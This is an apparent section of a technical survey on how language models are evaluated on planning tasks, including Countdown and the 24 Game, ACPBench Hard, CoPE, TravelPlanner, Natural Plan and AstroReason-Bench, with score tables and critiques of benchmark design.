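The 2025 experiments used three conventional language models and three prompting methods. Direct prompting asks for the solution immediately, and chain of thought asks for intermediate steps first. Tree of thoughts calls the model many times to suggest next steps and judge which states look promising.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved at least once in five attempts. The first number is for public 24 Game puzzles, and the second is for new four-number puzzles from the generator.

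| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 → 5 | 48 → 13 | 77 → 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 → 2 | 32 → 7 | 90 → 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6 → 2 | 8 → 2 | 83 → 28 |

With more than four numbers, every combination of model and method had a success rate below 10%. Single-attempt success rates were even lower. Llama with tree of thoughts averaged 48% on the public puzzles and 12% on the new ones.

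The most common errors were answers in the wrong format, results other than the target, and steps that used a number the player didn't have. Not all of these show poor search. Using an unavailable number, for example, is a failure to keep track of the state, like stacking a block on one that isn't clear in Blocksworld.

Language models did much better when they wrote code for a search instead of searching themselves. In AutoToS, the model writes code that lists the possible next states and recognizes the goal, and automatic tests help it correct mistakes. An ordinary depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, then solves the puzzles. The method needed fewer than five calls to the model for the entire dataset, and every solution it returned was correct. As with the ASP programs for Mystery Blocksworld, this success shows that a model can describe the problem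 in code.

### Memory or difficulty

The public puzzles came from a website, so the models had probably seen them in training. Katz and colleagues take the drop on new puzzles as strong evidence that memorization had raised the earlier scores. This is plausible because the 24 Game, with card values from 1 to 13, has only 1,820 different hands, and a training set could easily contain them all. Four numbers between 1 and 99 can form over four million combinations, not counting the choice of target.

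DeepSeek V3's fall from 38% to 5% with direct prompting fits this explanation best. A model that answers immediately has little room to search, so the 38% score suggests some recall. The tree of thoughts results are harder to interpret because the method does part of the searching.

However, the new puzzles may also be harder. The number 24 has eight divisors and is easy to build from small numbers, whereas the generator selects targets that are hard to reach. The comparison therefore changes difficulty as well as novelty. Tree of thoughts may also suit the 24 Game especially well, because its developers used those puzzles in their experiments.

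Difficulty alone can cause a large drop in scores. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) tested three reasoning models in June 2025 on an easier and a harder set of 24 Game puzzles, without letting them use code. Both sets use the same well-known game and the same target.

| Model | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% |

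o3's score fell by 63 points without any move from public to unpublished puzzles. An earlier test in *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found a similar fall for o1, from 73% to 27%.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. The most common mistake was to declare a puzzle impossible. Each prompt contained 25 puzzles, and a model that made this mistake once became more likely to repeat it on later ones. The harder set is also small. It repeats three puzzles and shares one with the easier set, which leaves 21 new ones. One of these uses the numbers 4, 4, 7 and 7 and has the solution (4 − 4/7) × 7, which a solver that considers only whole numbers will miss.

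A better comparison would match public and new puzzles by difficulty. A program can count the solutions of a four-number puzzle, so researchers could pair each public puzzle with a new one that has similar input numbers and the same number of solutions. If models still did better on the public puzzles, memorization would be a much stronger explanation.

Reasoning models would also need to attempt the new puzzles, but nobody seems to have published results for the latest models. The revised abstract of April 2026 still describes the benchmark as extremely challenging for existing approaches based on language models, but the 2025 results don't show that this is true of current reasoning models.

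### Easy, hard and easy again

Countdown puzzles don't keep getting harder as more numbers are added. Katz and colleagues tested ENHSP, a planner for numeric problems, and the depth-first search written with AutoToS. Both did worse on puzzles with about 7 to 17 numbers, then returned to 100% on larger ones. Beyond 30 numbers, ENHSP began to run out of time because its estimates of the distance to the goal took too long to calculate. The depth-first search makes no such estimates and did well on large puzzles, though it failed when it ran out of memory.

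The researchers write that they can't explain the pattern, but Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, had offered an explanation for a similar game. They drew k numbers and a target at random from 1 to M and let the player leave numbers unused. If the k numbers can produce about N different results, the chance that one of them is the target is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−N/M).

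N grows very quickly with k, so P jumps from near zero to near one within a narrow range of k. Lacasa and Luque found that P reaches one half at about k = 0.84 ln M + 0.39. For M = 1,000, this gives k = 6.2, which is close to the television game's six numbers with targets below 1,000.

Below the threshold, a program can quickly try every possibility and show that no solution exists. Well above it, solutions are so common that the program soon finds one. Near the threshold, it may have to search most of a large space for a rare solution. The generated puzzles of Katz and colleagues always have a solution and require every number, so the threshold doesn't carry over exactly, but the search space still grows and solutions also eventually become plentiful.

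Extra numbers can even make a puzzle easy for a person. With the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 12 and a target of 24, the player can make 24 from 4 × 6 and zero from 7 − 7. Multiplying that zero by 3, 5, 9 and 12 uses up the remaining numbers, and adding the result to 24 finishes the puzzle. If the rules allow zero, a solver needs only a few useful numbers and a way to make zero, no matter how many other numbers there are. One of Rahman and Mishra's easier puzzles, with the numbers 0, 15, 39 and 81, works the same way: 39 − 15 + 0 × 81 = 24.

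Katz and colleagues tested prompting methods on only 4 to 10 numbers, partly because tree of thoughts needs so many calls. Their results therefore don't show whether language models also find very large puzzles easier. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) reports one case at smaller sizes where success appeared to rise with more numbers. With the paper's search method, o3-mini solved 70.5% of puzzles with five numbers and 78.9% with seven. That is 67 and 75 successes out of 95 runs each, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. GPT-4o fell from 63.2% to 47.4% with the same method, and o3-mini fell from 52.6% to 13.3% with best-first search, which always continues from the state the model rates highest.

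Adding more numbers to each problem may thus make a benchmark easier without its developers noticing. Researchers have to measure difficulty at each size, and they can get a first estimate from a conventional search program, which takes little compute.

### What the hardness proof covers

Checking a Countdown solution is quick, so the problem is in NP. To prove that it is also as hard as any other problem in NP, the 2025 version of the paper uses inputs of the form e^x, which are convenient because e^x × e^y = e^(x+y) turns addition into multiplication. But the paper's definition of Countdown allows only natural numbers, and e^x is not a natural number for any positive whole number x. Replacing e with 2 wouldn't repair the proof by itself, because a valid proof must keep the size of the resulting Countdown problem manageable, and if x has 30 digits, 2^x has far too many to write down.

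The conclusion is still correct. *Arithmetic Expression Construction* (Alcock, Asif and colleagues, 2020) had already proved it for natural numbers, with all four operations and each number used exactly once. The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same product, P. In simplified form, it adds two more numbers, y − P and z − P, and sets the target to y × z.

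Take 2, 3, 4 and 6, which split into 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, so P is 12. With y = 100 and z = 1,000, the extra numbers are 88 and 988 and the target is 100,000. The split gives a solution:

(88 + 2 × 6) × (988 + 3 × 4) = 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

In the full construction, y and z are so large that only an equal split can reach the target. Anyone who could always solve Countdown quickly could therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

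Alcock and colleagues classify the problem as weakly NP-complete, which means that the proof depends on very large numbers. The proof doesn't show that puzzles with numbers below 100 are hard, and a computer can solve any four-number puzzle by trying every possibility. The classification is also consistent with the finding that large random puzzles are easy, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, not typical ones.

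The proof still offers some reassurance about methods leaking into training data. Unlike satisficing Blocksworld, Countdown has no efficient rule that solves every puzzle, assuming P does not equal NP. A model can learn useful tricks from that data, but it will still have to search on some puzzles.

### Training on the game

Countdown is now commonly used to train language models by reinforcement learning. It suits both training and testing because a program can generate the puzzles and check the results. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, uses a public set of 327,680 training puzzles and 1,024 test puzzles. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes Countdown among the Reasoning Gym tasks in its study of training.

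For some versions of the game, training data could cover a large share of all puzzles. The television show draws six numbers from 24 tiles, which allows only 13,243 selections. With targets from 100 to 999, there are about 11.9 million puzzles, some of them unsolvable. Nwadike and colleagues generated nearly 8 million worked examples for this version to train a model with just 3 million parameters. Some of these examples may share a puzzle, but the game is small enough that a computer can work through every puzzle.

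A model keeps what it has learned about Countdown even when the numbers are new. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on 500,000 Countdown puzzles, none with 24 as the target, and then testing it on the 24 Game to see whether the training would transfer. No test puzzle could have been in that training set, but the model had practised the same operations and the same kind of search.

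There is a shortcut for puzzles that need only addition and subtraction. For example, if the target is 65 and the numbers are 7, 19, 36 and 55, the sum of all four is 117, which is 52 too high. Changing a plus to a minus lowers the total by twice that number, so the numbers to subtract must add up to 26. Those are 7 and 19, so the solution is 36 + 55 − 7 − 19. Such puzzles are much easier for a model that has learned this shortcut than the number of possible sequences suggests.

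But training doesn't always teach good search. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows a model that had learned to skip almost all of its reasoning. Given 194, 229, 261 and 278 and a target of 406, it wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194, which equals 504. The shortcut would have solved the puzzle. The four numbers add up to 962, which is 556 above the target, and half of 556 is 278, so subtracting 278 from the sum of the other three gives 406.

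Training on Countdown can greatly raise the scores of small specialized models. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.9% on four-number puzzles after long training on the game. The large conventional models scored far lower on the new puzzles, although the two sets differ in difficulty. But high scores don't necessarily carry over even to slightly larger puzzles. In *Breaking Diffusion* (2026), a GPT-2 model with 6 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 94.1% of puzzles with three numbers, 31.9% with four and 4.3% with five. The paper's own method solved 44.4% with five.

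Changing the operations could help separate practice from more general ability. Katz and colleagues suggest adding operations or giving them different costs as future extensions. Researchers could, for instance, replace division with an invented operation that turns a and b into 2a − b. Scores should fall more for a model that depends on familiar tricks than for one that searches from the stated rules. The unfamiliar operation might also cause more calculation errors, so researchers would first need to check that the model can apply it correctly in isolation.

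## Component skills and added constraints: ACPBench Hard and CoPE

Researchers can also get new information from familiar domains such as Blocksworld. ACPBench Hard tests the parts of planning separately, such as identifying which actions are allowed in the current state. CoPE adds a sentence to a familiar problem to change what counts as a valid plan.

### Eight questions about one state

Researchers at IBM developed ACPBench to help locate the causes of failed plans. It has seven tasks, each testing one part of planning with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer options, because a planner has to come up with actions itself instead of choosing from a list of four, and adds an eighth task. The test has ten questions per task in each of 13 domains, or 1,040 in all. According to IBM, 11 of the domains come from classical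 planning, and the other two are the household simulation ALFWorld and a new domain called Swap.

The examples below use the three-block problem from the first section, as it stands after the second step. Block b is on a, blocks a and c are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have a on b and b on c.

| Task | What the model has to give | A correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | every action allowed now | (unstack b a), (pick-up c) |
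| Progression | the facts that a given action makes true and false | (unstack b a) makes (holding b) and (clear a) true, and (on b a), (clear b) and (handempty) false |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | (on a a) |
| Action reachability | an action that can never become applicable | (stack a a) |
| Validation | the first action in a sequence that isn't applicable | in (unstack b a), (pick-up c), the second, because the hand holds b |
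| Justification | a plan with one or two unnecessary actions removed | leave out (pick-up c), (put-down c) at the start |
| Landmarks | a fact that every plan must make true on the way | (holding b) |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal one step closer | (unstack b a) |

A landmark doesn't count if it is true at the start or part of the goal. In the two reachability tasks, "None" is the correct answer if everything is reachable.

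### Checking open answers by program

Applicability, progression and validation each have a single correct answer, so a program only has to compare the model's answer with the stored one. For justification, the program checks that the shortened plan still works and contains only actions from the original, in the same order.

The other four tasks can have many correct answers. The benchmark stores some answers known to be right or wrong and uses a classical planner to check the rest. Suppose a model names (holding b) as a landmark. The checker adds a new fact, "b has never been held", to both the initial state and the goal, and changes every action that lifts b so that it deletes this fact. Any plan for the altered task must then reach the goal without ever holding b. The model's answer is wrong if the planner finds such a plan and right if it proves that none exists.

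The planner also checks reachability answers by trying to make the named fact true, or to satisfy all the preconditions of the named action. The model is right if this is impossible. For the next action, an optimal planner compares the lengths of the shortest plans before and after the action, which must differ by exactly one step.

These four checks are PSPACE-complete in general, because each can require solving a planning problem or proving that it has no solution. Kokel and colleagues avoid some of this work by leaving out states where they can't tell whether any fact or action is unreachable.

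### Scores by task

Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS 120B | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 25 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 38 | 44 |
| Progression | 78 | 76 | 77 | 79 | 70 | 89 |
| Reachability | 32 | 32 | 24 | 68 | 60 | 66 |
| Action reachability | 1 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
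| Validation | 62 | 56 | 53 | 70 | 78 | 26 |
| Justification | 54 | 65 | 52 | 5 | 44 | 46 |
| Landmarks | 29 | 12 | 20 | 49 | 38 | 56 |
| Next action | 55 | 47 | 36 | 78 | 64 | 80 |

Outside progression, only 6 of the 105 scores exceed 65%, and all six belong to reasoning models. Action reachability was the hardest task, and the few correct answers required little insight. All eight of o1-mini's correct answers were "None", as were 9 of o1-preview's 16. Another four from o1-preview relied only on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself.

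Some of the low scores probably reflect the test setup more than the models' ability. In validation, 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one position. If those counted as correct, its score would rise from 26% to about 90%. The actions in the published sample question are numbered from zero, with no note explaining this. The numbering can't explain all of the off-by-one errors, though, because o1-preview's answers were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

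Most models had an output limit of 1,000 tokens, and the GPT-OSS models had a limit of 4,000. This is very little for a reasoning model. QwQ, for example, needed about 3,600 tokens for an ordinary four-block problem. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the conventional DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight tasks, probably because it often ran out of tokens before answering.

### Later models

Huang and colleagues, who separated two planning abilities in their study, ran newer open models on the same questions and gave the Qwen3.5 models up to 32,768 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93% on validation, or 96% with a memory of its earlier attempts. Validation therefore leaves little room for improvement, even for a mid-sized open model. The same may be true of justification, which their analysis ranks as the easiest of the eight tasks. Scores on the other tasks were 76% for progression, 57% for reachability, 54%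 for landmarks, 39% for applicability and only 7% for action reachability.

Open-ended questions are much harder than the original formats. Averaged over all models and prompting methods, accuracy on applicability was 16% when models had to list the applicable actions and 82% when they had to judge a single action with yes or no. Accumulated errors could explain this gap, since a model that is right 82% of the time would get nine judgements in a row right about 17% of the time if its errors were independent. On action reachability, models came up with an impossible action 3% of the time, but picked one out of four options 66% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

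Huang and colleagues didn't test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5. The closest evidence on those comes from *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), which uses Petri nets, networks in which tokens move between places. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens, much as an action can be taken only if its preconditions are met. The questions include whether a transition can ever fire and how many states the network can reach within a given number of steps.

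With the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96% of the easy questions and 78% of the hard ones, where guessing would give about 25%. With medium effort, it answered only 31% of the hard ones. Frontier models can therefore answer related questions well with enough reasoning effort. But these scores average over several tasks, none of which requires listing the allowed actions.

### Long plans without a full list of actions

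Frontier models can write valid plans of over a thousand steps, but capable models fail to list the allowed actions in a single state.

The models are partly different, since the longest plans come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and the scores above come from older or smaller models. o1-preview has results on both kinds of test, and they agree in Blocksworld, where it solved nearly all the small problems and listed exactly the allowed actions in all ten states. Its failures were in other domains. The next table compares its lists with its choice of a next action in nine of the 13 domains, with ten questions per task in each domain. Overlap is the number of actions that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

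| Domain | Allowed actions, on average | Perfect lists | Average overlap | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 2.8 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Grid | 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Blocksworld | 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Ferry | 5.0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Grippers | 6.1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Floortile | 9.5 | 20% | 73% | 80% |
| Logistics | 9.5 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Swap | 37.8 | 30% | 63% | 90% |
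| ALFWorld | 66.2 | 0% | 20% | 90% |

All-or-nothing scoring explains much of the failure in Floortile, where most of the lists were nearly right. But across all 13 domains, scoring by overlap would raise o1-preview's result only from 44% to 57%.

In Logistics, o1-preview's lists were either perfect or contained practically no correct actions. The model could clearly write Logistics actions, since it usually named a correct next one. Running out of tokens before answering would produce this pattern. In Grippers, it failed at both tasks, and no tested model chose a correct next action more than 30% of the time. The models may have gotten the format of that domain's actions wrong.

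ALFWorld provides the best evidence that a model can plan without listing every allowed action. o1-preview never produced the full list, which averaged 66 actions, but it chose a useful next action in nine of ten cases. A random choice among the allowed actions would be right about 3% of the time. Blocksworld's two-stage rule also needs only one suitable action at each step, whereas a search program may miss the only plan if it overlooks an allowed action. Following a procedure mainly requires knowing whether an action is allowed and what it changes, and models do relatively well on progression and validation, the tasks that test this.

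Token limits and outdated models can't explain everything, because Qwen3.5-27B had far more tokens and still produced a perfect list only 39% of the time. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to give one frontier model both kinds of test with the same generous token limit. They could take states from the model's own successful plans and ask it to list all the actions allowed in each state.

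If the lists were complete, older models and tight limits would explain the puzzle. If the lists missed an action or two, and more as they grew longer, that would suggest strict scoring was the cause. If the lists left out mostly irrelevant actions but nearly always included the one the model had used in its plan, the model would probably be following a procedure. Such a model should also do worse in unfamiliar domains where a plausible step can lead to a dead end.

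### CoPE: one more sentence

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) still ask for a whole plan but add a constraint to the problem. Their benchmark, CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), uses problems from Blocksworld and CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. Each constraint is one hand-written sentence, and they divide the constraints into four types. In the paper's example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands next to them, and the task is to reverse the stack.

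| Type | Added sentence, paraphrased | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 4 actions: put red on the table, then blue on red |
| Initial state | All three blocks are on the table. | 2 actions: put blue on red |
| Goal | You want all three blocks on the table. | 2 actions: put red on the table |
| Action | After moving red, you must move yellow immediately. | 6 actions: as without a constraint, but lift yellow and set it down again in between |
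| State | No stack may ever be more than one block high. | no plan exists |

The researchers wrote 100 constraints for each domain. Pairing each constraint with 100 problems gives 10,000 constrained problems per domain, but the experiments use one hand-picked problem per constraint. The 100 Blocksworld constraints fall into only 23 families of similar sentences.

For each pair, the researchers also changed the PDDL so that VAL can check the constraint along with everything else. To express "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", they leave the effects of the stack action unchanged and add a condition to its precondition, shown here with the variable names from the first section:

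```
:precondition (and (clear ?under) (holding ?b)
                   (not (do-not-stack ?b ?under)))
```

The initial state gets one more fact, (do-not-stack block1 block2). VAL then rejects any plan that stacks block1 on block2.

In the problem paired with this constraint, block1 sits on block7 and five other blocks stand alone on the table. The goal is to have block2 on block5 and a tower of blocks 4, 7, 6 and 1 from bottom to top. The two-stage rule puts block1 on the table and then builds both towers, which takes ten actions. It never puts block1 on block2, so a model following the rule would pass even if it ignored the added sentence. The rule stacks one block on another only when the goal requires it, so banning a particular placement can affect the rule only if the goal includes that placement.

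### Scores with and without constraints

The models either wrote plans directly or translated the problem into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. In the translation results below, they wrote PDDL for the original problem and then edited it to add the constraint. Each cell shows the percentages of correct plans without and with constraints. The results cover ordinary Blocksworld with 2 to 15 blocks, a version with 50 blocks and a renamed version.

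| Model | Direct, ordinary | Direct, 50 blocks | Direct, renamed | PDDL, ordinary | PDDL, 50 blocks | PDDL, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 42 | 88 → 25 | 97 → 74 | 71 → 43 | 100 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 44 → 31 | 24 → 15 | 75 → 42 | 41 → 19 | 82 → 23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 92 → 48 | 68 → 25 | 33 → 12 | 66 → 37 | 26 → 24 | 99 → 33 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69 → 27 | 10 → 8 | 11 → 15 | 41 → 22 | 28 → 12 | 66 → 15 |
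| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 4 → 3 | 10 → 4 | 27 → 14 | 7 → 5 | 84 → 27 |

Adding constraints makes a nearly saturated test informative again. Three models score between 91% and 98% when they plan directly on ordinary Blocksworld, but the best score with constraints is 59%.

A constraint also lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score when the model translated the problem and the constraint into PDDL in one step and left the search to a planner. The score fell from 97% to 60%, almost exactly as much as when the model planned directly. Most of that loss must come from misunderstanding the constraint or expressing it wrongly, so the drop in direct planning doesn't show that the models are bad at searching for constrained plans. Editing the PDDL in a separate step raised the constrained score to 74%.

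This is even clearer in the renamed version, where DeepSeek V3.2 translated 99% of the problems well enough for the planner to solve them, but only 33% once it had to include a constraint. PDDL3, an extension of PDDL with built-in syntax for constraints, generally didn't help, because the models made more syntax errors in it.

The wording may cause some of the failures. A constraint about the initial state or the goal is supposed to replace part of the original description. If a model instead tries to satisfy both the old goal of reversing the stack and the new goal of having every block on the table, no plan exists. Having people who didn't write the constraints solve a sample would show how many are ambiguous.

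*LexiCon* (2025) also adds constraints to known domains but requires a shortest plan. In one of its problems, an agent could reach a red ball in four actions without the constraints. That plan fails because the constraints forbid the agent from unlocking a certain door and require it to visit one room and later have a box in another.

Running a classical planner on CoPE's original problems and validating its plans against the constrained versions would show how often the constraints matter. The share of plans that passed would be the score of a solver that ignores the added constraints, and this baseline would make a model's score easier to interpret.

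## Travel plans and space missions: realistic planning tests

CoPE adds one constraint to a block-stacking problem, whereas a holiday plan has to satisfy a dozen at once. The planner must also first find out what rooms cost, how to reach the destination and what the travellers like. Blocksworld doesn't test this search for information, because classical planning assumes complete information. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models on such realistic tasks, first with travel requests and later with satellite schedules.

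### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model has six tools for searching a fixed database of nearly four million entries, most of them flights. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so all the requests are solvable. The researchers then reset each budget to match the cost of that plan, because a generous budget would have let too many plans pass.

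GPT-4 Turbo first extracts the transport, meals, attractions and accommodation from each answer. Scripts then check eight "commonsense" constraints, which the request doesn't state, and the "hard" constraints that it does state, such as the budget. A plan passes only if it meets all of them.

### One travel request

Here is an invented request in the same style. Two friends in Minneapolis want to spend 14 to 16 March in Chicago with their dog, for at most $900. They want a flat to themselves and Mexican food at least once, and they refuse to fly. They would also like a relaxed pace and not too many museums.

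| Requirement | Kind | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of at most $900 | hard | yes, by adding up the listed prices |
| Entire flat, dog allowed | hard | yes, if the listing gives the room type and rules |
| Mexican food at least once | hard | yes, from the restaurant's cuisine label |
| No flights | hard | yes |
| Stay long enough for the flat's minimum | unstated | yes |
| No restaurant twice | unstated | yes |
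| Not too many museums | preference | only after someone sets a number |
| Relaxed pace | preference | only through a substitute, such as two attractions a day |
| A weekend that both friends enjoy | preference | no |

Suppose the friends need a flat for two nights, the drive costs $160, and meals cost $300. A flat at $210 a night brings the total to $880. Another at $150 a night brings it to $760, but that plan fails because the owner requires a stay of at least three nights.

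A plan can also fail because the model overlooked the dog, invented a restaurant or added up meals for one person instead of two. GPT-4 Turbo, which extracts the plan, might also misread a valid one. The score is zero in every case, although only the choice of flat has much to do with planning. Xie and colleagues saw agents repeatedly search for dates outside 2022, the year the database covers, and then give up.

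Preferences such as "a relaxed pace" are hard to turn into exact rules. Under a limit of two attractions a day, a plan with two attractions at opposite ends of the city passes, while a slow walk past three monuments fails. Researchers can instead have a language model judge the plan, as *TripScore* (2025) does for the more subjective parts of its score, but then the result depends on that model's judgment. TravelPlanner leaves such preferences out, so its checks are exact but cover only part of what travellers want.

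### Why GPT-4 scored 0.6%

GPT-4 Turbo produced valid plans for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to search for information itself, and for 4.4% when the researchers chose the cities and put the necessary information in the prompt. The next table shows its results on the easiest requests, which are for one person and have a budget as the only hard constraint.

| Check | Model searches | Information supplied |
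|---|---|---|
| Every item is in the database | 37% | 76% |
| Nothing important is missing | 53% | 95% |
| The route between cities makes sense | 45% | 99% |
| Stays meet the minimum number of nights | 47% | 37% |
| The trip is within budget | 10% | 37% |
| All checks | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Much of the failure therefore came from trouble finding and recording information. Even when given the information, models still struggled to meet the budget and minimum-stay requirements, which each depend on several choices at once.

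Xie and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider their constraints as a whole. But requiring a plan to pass every check could produce much the same result. When given the information it needed, GPT-4 Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks on the test set, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent and each had an 80.6% chance of being passed, a plan would pass all eight about 18% of the time.

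### Near the ceiling, with a checker

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) solved all 180 of TravelPlanner's validation requests with models from 2024. A language model writes a set of plans, and a program scores each one and lists the constraints it violates. The model then combines and revises the better plans. The whole process generates up to 800 plans per request.

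With a single answer, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of the requests and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 11.7%. Flash solved 55.6% with up to 800 independent answers. With the evolutionary method, it solved 95.6%, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the rest. Repetition alone can't explain this improvement, so the feedback must have helped a great deal.

Scores for other systems vary widely. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the validation set for a system that runs GPT-4o in several stages, with up to eight rounds of refinement. *ATLAS* (2025) reports 23.3% on the same set for a team of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. System design evidently matters more here than the model's age.

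TravelPlanner is thus saturated for the best systems that can use a checker while they plan. This is a reasonable way to build a travel assistant, since software can also add up prices for real customers. But the near-perfect scores measure the model and the checker together, and the results for models working alone are too old to show how current models would do.

### Natural Plan and the missing day

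*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to search for information by including the output of tools such as Google Flights and Google Maps in the prompt. Its three tasks are finding a time for a meeting, arranging to meet friends around a city, and planning a trip through several cities with direct flights. The best model on trip planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 34.8%, and every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

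*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) says that the trip problems have enough constraints to leave only one solution. A program can therefore score an answer simply by comparing it with the stored one. But if the stored answer contains a mistake or follows an unusual convention, a sensible plan counts as wrong.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* gives recent scores for models working alone.

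| Model | Calendar | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |

The paper describes the benchmark as already saturated, but GPT-5.4 scored poorly on trips. The researchers read the problems and found that the stored answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. For example, a five-day trip with three days in Paris and then three in Rome works only if day 3, the day of the flight, counts for both. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only for the departure city, which would leave just two days for Rome. GPT-5.4 probably does the same, since it did as well as Gemini on meetings. If so, the 93-point gap between the two models on trips would reflect a counting convention rather than their ability to plan.

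Some calendar problems have several valid answers but only one stored solution, so even a perfect model could lose points. The judge, GPT-5-mini, also adds noise when it decides whether an answer matches the stored one. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score on meetings varied by 12 percentage points. A program that checks the constraints directly would solve both problems, and one more sentence in the prompt could specify how to count travel days.

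The paper also argues that these tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning. In a constraint satisfaction problem, the solver looks for values that meet all the conditions together, such as a free hour in everyone's calendar, and no action changes what is possible afterwards. Lee and colleagues left out the calendar task because a program can solve it by trying every half-hour slot, and an eight-hour day has only 16.

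### The case for realistic tasks, and the objection

Supporters of realistic tests argue that older planning tests leave out most of what makes planning hard for people. Xie and colleagues point out that a traveller's choices depend on one another over several days, that some constraints are unstated, and that the planner has to find the facts. People can still make these plans, and the trained annotators working with Xie and colleagues took about 12 minutes on each.

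*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) argues that real users reveal their preferences as a conversation goes on, and that an assistant should recognize requests it can't fulfil. Its benchmark covers both and stores the results of real tool calls so others can repeat the tests.

These additions keep travel planning difficult for current models. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. It invented no facts in 94.9% of the solvable requests and correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible ones. But it met all of the traveller's explicit and implicit needs in only 50.7% of the solvable requests. The overall score therefore depends mostly on meeting these needs, which are the hardest part to define because someone has to decide what a traveller's description implies.

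Katz and colleagues, who proposed Countdown, object that travel planning is too "fuzzy" for rigorous evaluation. That goes too far for TravelPlanner, whose scripts check budgets and minimum stays exactly. The objection better fits tests that score implicit needs.

### AstroReason-Bench: scheduling satellites

Most of the constraints on a space mission come from physical laws, so a task can be realistic and still have exact rules. In January 2026, *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) tested six language models on five such tasks. The table compares the best agent with the best conventional method on each task.

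| Task | What the agent schedules | Measure | Best agent | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatNet | antenna time for competing deep-space missions | unmet demand (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Revisit optimization | repeated observations of the same places | average gap between them | 18.8 hours | 13.7 hours |
| Regional coverage | strips of images across large regions | area covered | 11% | 3% |
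| Stereo imaging | pairs of images from different angles | targets with a valid pair | 18% | 0% |
| Latency optimization | relay links between distant ground stations | time connected | 7% | 0% |

A simulator enforces the constraints. Batteries can't run below zero, and a satellite has to send data to the ground before its storage overflows. It also needs time to turn between targets. If α is its angular acceleration and ω its top turning speed, a turn through an angle θ takes

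2√(θ/α) if θ < ω²/α, and θ/ω + ω/α otherwise.

A satellite with a top turning speed of 1° per second and an acceleration of 0.1° per second squared takes 30 + 10 = 40 seconds to turn 30°, plus a fixed time to settle. The simulator can therefore reject a schedule that leaves only 35 seconds between the observations before and after the turn, without anyone having to judge whether the schedule seems reasonable.

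SatNet's scoring also penalizes schedules that neglect some missions in favor of others. For each mission, U is the share of requested antenna time that the schedule leaves unmet. The score is the square root of the average U², so lower is better. With two missions, the score is 0.50 if each gets half its time, but rises to 0.71 if one gets all its time and the other gets none. All six models left at least one mission with no time.

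Each model attempted five cases per task, with two hours for each. It worked as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and could query the simulator and write Python programs.

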